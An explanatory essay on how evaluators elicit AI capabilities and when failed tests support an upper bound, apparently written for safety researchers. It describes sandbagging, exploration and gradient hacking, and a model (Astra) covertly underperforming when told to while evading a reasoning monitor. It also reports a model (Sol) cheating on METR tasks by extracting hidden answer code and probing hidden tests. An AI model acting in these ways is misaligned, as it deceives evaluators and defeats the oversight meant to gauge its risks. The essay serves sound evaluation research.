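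The second task was to draw up hospital rotas that satisfy a list of rules. The untrained model succeeded 12% of the time, so almost every problem yielded a success within 64 rollouts. Training used more than 1,000 successes, but the success rate fell to 4%. When training was repeated with ten times as many rollouts, the rate ended at 5%.

This evaluator saves 1,000 of the untrained model's successful rotas and trains new copies of the model on them. Copies trained at the original learning rate solve 5% of new problems. Copies trained at a tenth of that rate, with three different seeds, solve between 55% and 60%. The evaluator therefore diagnoses optimisation difficulty, probably because the original updates were too large.

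### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Both invented evaluators raised the score by training, so they may have taught the model something it couldn't do before. Li and Liu treat successes from wide sampling of the base model as the key evidence that training amplified an existing behaviour. Both evaluators have such successes, but the evidence is weaker for the accounting files, where a few of the 50 successes in 100,000 rollouts could be flukes.

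Testing on new problems is necessary to rule out memorised answers, but a model that learned a new skill in training will also do well on them. It is more informative to test parts of the skill that the training examples left out. Suppose an evaluator demonstrates the merging function on five lists of daytime meetings, and the model then also handles meetings that run past midnight, which it had got wrong before. The demonstrations didn't cover midnight, so the model must have known how to deal with it or worked it out from other knowledge. If it handles only daytime meetings, it may have learned a narrow new skill, or training may have revealed only part of an old one.

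The evaluator can also give the same examples to a model that lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. The 29 DeepSeek-R1 solutions helped the large Qwen model a great deal but the smaller ones only a little, which is consistent with the large model already having most of what it needed. But large models may also learn new things from fewer examples, so the comparison isn't decisive.

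### Counting the bits

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much a model had to learn. They reason that revealing an existing ability should take very little information, while teaching a new one should take a lot.

They start with the model's loss on each training answer just before it trains on that answer. In bits, this is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so a blind guess among four options costs 2 bits. The sum over all *n* examples is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has an identical model and trains it in the same way. They then subtract what *n* new answers would cost with the fully trained model:

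excess description length = total loss on first seeing each example − *n* × final test loss

If the training answers are random, the measure is close to zero on average, because memorising them does not help the model with new answers. The measure therefore counts only information that carries over to the test, not the amount of training.

Two models might each learn from 100 four-option questions, starting with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finishing at 0.1. The first model's loss is 2 bits on the first question, 1 bit on the second and 0.1 on each of the other 98. Its excess description length, which is the total loss above the final 0.1 per answer, is 1.9 + 0.9, or 2.8 bits. The second model's loss falls by 0.019 bits with every example, so its excess description length is about 96 bits. The two models have the same score before training and the same score after it, but the second absorbed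 more than 30 times as much information.

A couple of examples can be enough when the model only has to find out which of its abilities the task needs. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", which a model might answer with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer the evaluator wants, and the model doesn't need to learn any arithmetic.

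The amount learned *per example* also changes differently in the two models as the dataset grows. In the quick model above, it falls from 0.28 bits with 10 examples to 0.028 with 100. In the slow one, it rises from about 0.10 to 0.96. Donoway and colleagues expect a steady fall when training reveals an ability, and an initial rise when it teaches one that has several parts. If a task involves 20 equally common concepts and each example covers one at random, the model needs about 72 examples on average to see them all, and the examples become more valuable as it sees more of the concepts. Learning the answer format can produce a misleading early fall, so the researchers recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

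They also preview experiments with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the most persuasive one, teaching the model a skill such as multiplication before the measurement made later training on a related task look like elicitation, and reduced the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026), the empirical companion, reports the same contrast across several model families and kinds of task, and finds that a single example is sometimes enough to reveal an ability.

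The measure has a serious weakness for an evaluator who suspects optimisation difficulty, because it depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the quick model had trained with a learning rate so low that it improved evenly over 50 examples before reaching the same final loss. Its excess description length would be about 48 bits instead of 2.8, and poor optimisation would have made an existing ability look like a new one. Training that fails completely also gives a value near zero, so a low value is evidence of an existing ability only if performance has improved.

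The loss can also fall without any gain in ability, as it did for the smaller Qwen models. Donoway and colleagues describe their measure as one of prediction, not understanding. They have so far developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, so an evaluator who used RL can't simply apply it to the training log.

### Counting the parameters

An evaluator can also limit how many of the model's parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters could recover 95% of the gap.

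A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That seems too little to teach a model much mathematics, so the model probably already had most of what it needed. But this comparison uses full fine-tuning as the target. If full fine-tuning failed to bring out everything the model could do, an evaluator who recovered 95% of the gap would still underestimate the model.

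A small *percentage* of trainable parameters is much weaker evidence. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation*, a form of fine-tuning with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning also improved the 32-billion-parameter model substantially. But that is still roughly 10 million parameters, which could store far more information than a short paragraph contains.

*Quantifying Elicitation* describes its results as "a potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching, but nobody has yet established a number of bits or parameters that separates the two on every task. The measurements can still matter to an evaluator who follows METR's standard and counts some further training as part of what a model can do. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to unlock an ability that needs little data and computation, whereas one that needs teaching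 is harder to obtain.

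## What may an evaluator conclude when every attempt fails?

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into 30 simulated company networks, ten times each, and all 300 attempts fail. By the rule of three, the average success rate is probably below about 1%. Ten failures on a single network are much weaker evidence, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Both limits apply only to the prompt, tools and token budget that the evaluator used.

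One genuine success would establish more than repeated failures do, because it would show that the model can do at least that much, which is a *lower bound* on its capability. To treat a model as harmless, an evaluator needs an *upper bound*, a limit that the model can't exceed even for people who try harder than the evaluator did.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity because the model found and exploited unknown security flaws during testing. A lower bound on the model's capabilities was enough for that conclusion. OpenAI kept Astra below Critical in biology because the model missed the threshold on all four current tests. That conclusion needs an upper bound, yet OpenAI describes its evaluations as a "lower bound on potential capabilities" and accepts that better prompts, fine-tuning or longer rollouts could bring out more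 capability.

### From failed tests to an upper bound

To turn a low score into an upper bound, somebody has to argue that the elicitation was good enough. Redwood Research sets out such an argument for a model that the evaluator has fine-tuned on the dangerous task. It has three premises:

- **Coverage:** if the model underperforms on the test problems, it also underperforms on the training problems.
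- **Signal:** underperforming in training leads to a lower reward or a higher loss.
- **Removal:** when training penalises underperformance, it gets rid of it, on the test problems as well.

Training can fail to cover a problem when there are few tasks. In Redwood Research's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms only on collusion (secretly cooperating with another AI), there is an even chance that the training tasks don't include it.

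Coverage can also fail within one task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues text that somebody else wrote, while in the test it continues its own. A model that detected this difference could imitate well in training and do badly in the test. The evaluator can make the difference harder to detect by inserting human-written text into the model's answers at irregular points. Poor generalisation, an optimisation difficulty, produces the same gap between training and test performance without any strategy on the model's part.

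When exploration is so difficult that every rollout fails, RL has no training signal with which to penalise underperformance. Demonstrations restore that signal, but only up to the demonstrator's level.

Optimisation difficulty is mainly a problem for removal. Redwood Research also discusses two ways a model could deliberately interfere with training. In *exploration hacking*, the model avoids promising strategies so that training never reinforces them. In *gradient hacking*, the model performs very badly whenever training begins to change its goal, so that training moves away from that change. Nobody knows whether gradient hacking would work, and it would probably require very advanced abilities.

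An evaluator who only prompts the model usually tests a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This training should remove habits that appear across many tasks, such as a general aversion to harmful topics, but it might not remove sandbagging on a few important tasks. The evaluator therefore has to argue separately that sandbagging is unlikely. They could argue, for example, that the model is unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, or that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models.

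Astra's results suggest that innocent-looking reasoning is now weak evidence that a low score reflects a model's real ability. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra can therefore sandbag covertly when told to, but these results don't show that it does so unprompted.

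Astra also broke the trend on a protein-binding test, in which the model had to find the one protein in five that binds to a target. Astra and a helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, although the older Sol had scored 7.6%. The main flaw that OpenAI reports is a variable name containing "single_true", which let some earlier checkpoints infer how many proteins were correct. That would raise scores, so it doesn't explain the zero. OpenAI has retired the test, and an unexplained zero like this is poor support for an upper bound.

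### How much can a finite set of tests establish?

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when results on some tasks justify a claim about a whole family of tasks. Their evaluator knows the family and can ask a fixed model any question, but sees only the scores and can't retrain the model or look inside it.

A model's average success rate is fairly easy to estimate. If the test questions are drawn at random from the source that matters, about 2,050 of them are enough to estimate it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, for any model.

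With several sources, such as different groups of users, the cost depends on how much they overlap. If they have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw every question from one shared pool, *q*, and give each result more weight for the sources where that question is more common. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests this requires is at most on the order of

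(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

where *m* is the number of sources, ε the error allowed in each estimate and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. *V* measures how badly the best shared pool fits the source it fits worst. For a source *p*, the misfit is the average of (*p*/*q* − 1)² over questions from the pool.

Suppose each of 1,000 sources draws evenly from a different half of one question bank. The ratio *p*/*q* is then always 0 or 2, so *V* is at most 1. Ignoring constant factors, a shared pool needs about 1/500 as many tests as separate testing.

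An average isn't enough if the safety decision depends on no prompt at all producing a certain output. For this case, Wu and colleagues study functions that take *n* bits and return 0 or 1, and ask how well an evaluator can count the inputs that return 1. If the number of tests *T* and the allowed error *M* satisfy

*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*n* − 2)

then no testing method can get the count within *M* at least two-thirds of the time for every function that a small circuit can compute. The proof hides 2*M* + 1 ones in a random run of consecutive inputs. An evaluator who never tests an input in that run sees only zeros, exactly as if there were no ones to find. With 40-bit inputs, 137 million tests can't reliably distinguish a function with no ones from a function with 2,001.

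In the paper, a 1 marks a wrong answer, but the mathematics is the same if it marks a dangerous one. The password-locked models are a practical example, because their hidden ability appears on only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

The theorem describes a worst case, and some kinds of function are much easier to test. A parity function reports whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. If it uses the wrong set, it gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the fault about once in a million. Nothing guarantees that a language model's dangerous outputs are spread as evenly across its inputs.

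The theorem also doesn't apply to an evaluator who retrains the model. Fine-tuning on one demonstration often unlocked the password-locked models without anybody guessing the password. This is a good reason to fine-tune a model before claiming an upper bound on its capabilities, instead of only asking it more questions.

### Fine-tuning a model to be dangerous

OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and modify. The company argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing such a model should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious person could feasibly make.

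*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team played that attacker by training the larger model with OpenAI's own RL methods. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero. They also trained it to use a web browser on biology problems, and to solve 264 hacking puzzles.

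Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, the tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the others. o3 is below OpenAI's High risk level. Hacking scores barely changed, and in simulated networks every model scored 0% without hints.

To support this conclusion, Wallace and colleagues did more than repeat the failed attempts. They trained the model to imitate a stronger model's successes, and let it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither change raised its scores on the hacking puzzles by more than 4 points. They also examined how it failed. The original model never refused on the hacking tests, but it managed time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. They interpret these failures as a lack of general skill at long tasks. That's plausible, but giving up early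 can also be a sign of exploration difficulty, especially if hints help.

They extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have elicited the model's full capabilities. Their training data was small and left out some skills, their scaffolding was simple, and they didn't restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. OpenAI's safety advisers nevertheless concluded that the tuned models had not reached the High level in either field.

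### What developers disclose about elicitation

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports using "a variety of elicitation methods" and gives more detail for particular tests. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of how coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45 respectively, against a threshold of 0.75. Because the helpful-only version also missed both thresholds, refusals don't explain the shortfalls. Training on the task itself might still have raised the scores.

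The protein task is deliberately easier than designing something new. OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly on the easier problem probably can't do the harder one. This makes a failure more informative if the harder problem requires the same skill.

Anthropic sometimes relies on comparisons between models. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If the tests of Fable 5 underestimated it, the conclusion about Opus 5 could be wrong for the same reason.

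Anthropic has also looked for signs of underperformance directly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of sampling 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This could reveal a common problem, but one that occurs in one transcript in 5,000 would probably not have appeared in the sample.

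Small details about budgets can change what a failure means. One section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave the budget as a million tokens, and Anthropic corrected this to unlimited six days later. A failure under a million-token budget might mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

Outside testers also have limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. In the results OpenAI published, the institute says that limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis and that it couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

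### One model, three scores

In June, METR (2026) reported three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

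| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

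The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts. Nobody knows how many of the five it would have solved honestly. Counting them all as failures is a cautious way to support a claim that the model is capable, but it would be reckless to conclude from the resulting score that the model isn't.

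Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated doesn't solve this, because the model may cheat most on the hardest tasks. In Sol's case, discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research.

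Refusals raise the same problem. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% with refusals counted as failures and 90.00% with them counted as successes. Excluding refusals would give about 86%. The threshold was 80%, so whether Astra passed depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI uses the higher figure in its risk assessment, which is right for an upper bound.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

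Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect if the decision leaves room for error, which Redwood Research calls a safety margin. Suppose an evaluator's procedure recovers at least three-quarters of the known ceiling on every password-locked model tested. A new model that scores 50% might then be able to reach about 67%, which is below a danger threshold of 80%. A model that scores 65% might be able to reach about 87%, so the evaluator couldn't call it safe.

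This calculation doesn't help when every attempt fails, because zero divided by three-quarters is still zero. The evaluator can instead measure how close the failed attempts came to succeeding. ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests OpenAI used on Astra, awards credit for 16 stages on the way to taking control of a program. A model that never gets past the second stage is more reassuring than one that often reaches the fifteenth, even if neither finishes.

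Evaluators also can't use locked models to measure how much a procedure misses when nobody knows a model's maximum capability. Redwood Research warns that some abilities may be so hard to elicit that a developer can't build a test case for them.

Even a sound upper bound on a model's capabilities can become outdated as prompts, tools and training methods improve. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests with the new methods and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer that releases the weights can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded, so its original safety margin has to allow for years of other people's progress.

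Testers can also check their forecasts against later models. After evaluating GPT-5, METR predicted that similar models with incremental improvements were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by operating and spreading without human control. It later estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes (range 75 to 350). METR judged that this estimate fit the trend and that the model was a low-risk improvement.

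### How much effort is enough?

An evaluator can always try another prompt or train for another week, so establishing an upper bound on everything a model could ever do is impractical. Redwood Research argues that an evaluator only needs to be better at eliciting the model's capabilities than the people it is worried about. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The team has less than the whole open-source community, but both the team and the terrorists can use the methods that community publishes.

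This reply is convincing for a known group of attackers, but less so for a service with a huge number of ordinary users, because together they make far more attempts than any evaluator. After 10,000 failed rollouts, the success rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 300 successes.

An argument based on the attackers' budget also doesn't cover a model that holds back of its own accord. The evaluator then has to outmatch the model's knowledge of what it can do, and the attackers' budget doesn't show how much effort that would take. Redwood Research treats such models as a separate problem for the same reason.

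### What a report should state

To let readers judge exploration difficulty, a report should give the number of independent rollouts and successes on each problem, and the resulting limit on *p*. It should also describe the prompts, tools and budget, give the number of attempts that ended because the budget ran out, and identify the version of the model. Anthropic, for instance, released one model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards on dangerous topics, so the same question can get different answers.

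To judge optimisation difficulty, the reader needs to know where the training examples came from, how many successful attempts the updates used, and how scores changed on training problems and new ones. Results from other learning rates and random seeds, and from the same procedure on a model whose best achievable score is known, would show whether the score depends on one lucky or unlucky run.

The report should also say how the evaluator scored cheating and refusals, and give the results under alternative scoring rules. It should name the users or attackers whose effort the evaluator tried to match, say when or why the tests will be repeated, and disclose any conditions on publication. For example, OpenAI reviewed METR's report on Sol and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

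Reporting only that the model failed all 300 attempts on the 30 simulated networks gives readers too little information to interpret the result. A more useful report might add that 120 attempts ran out of tokens, that none of the others got past the first password, and that the evaluator never tried fine-tuning. Readers would then know that the failures are evidence of what this agent can't do within this budget, and that the model could still succeed with a longer run or a single demonstration.
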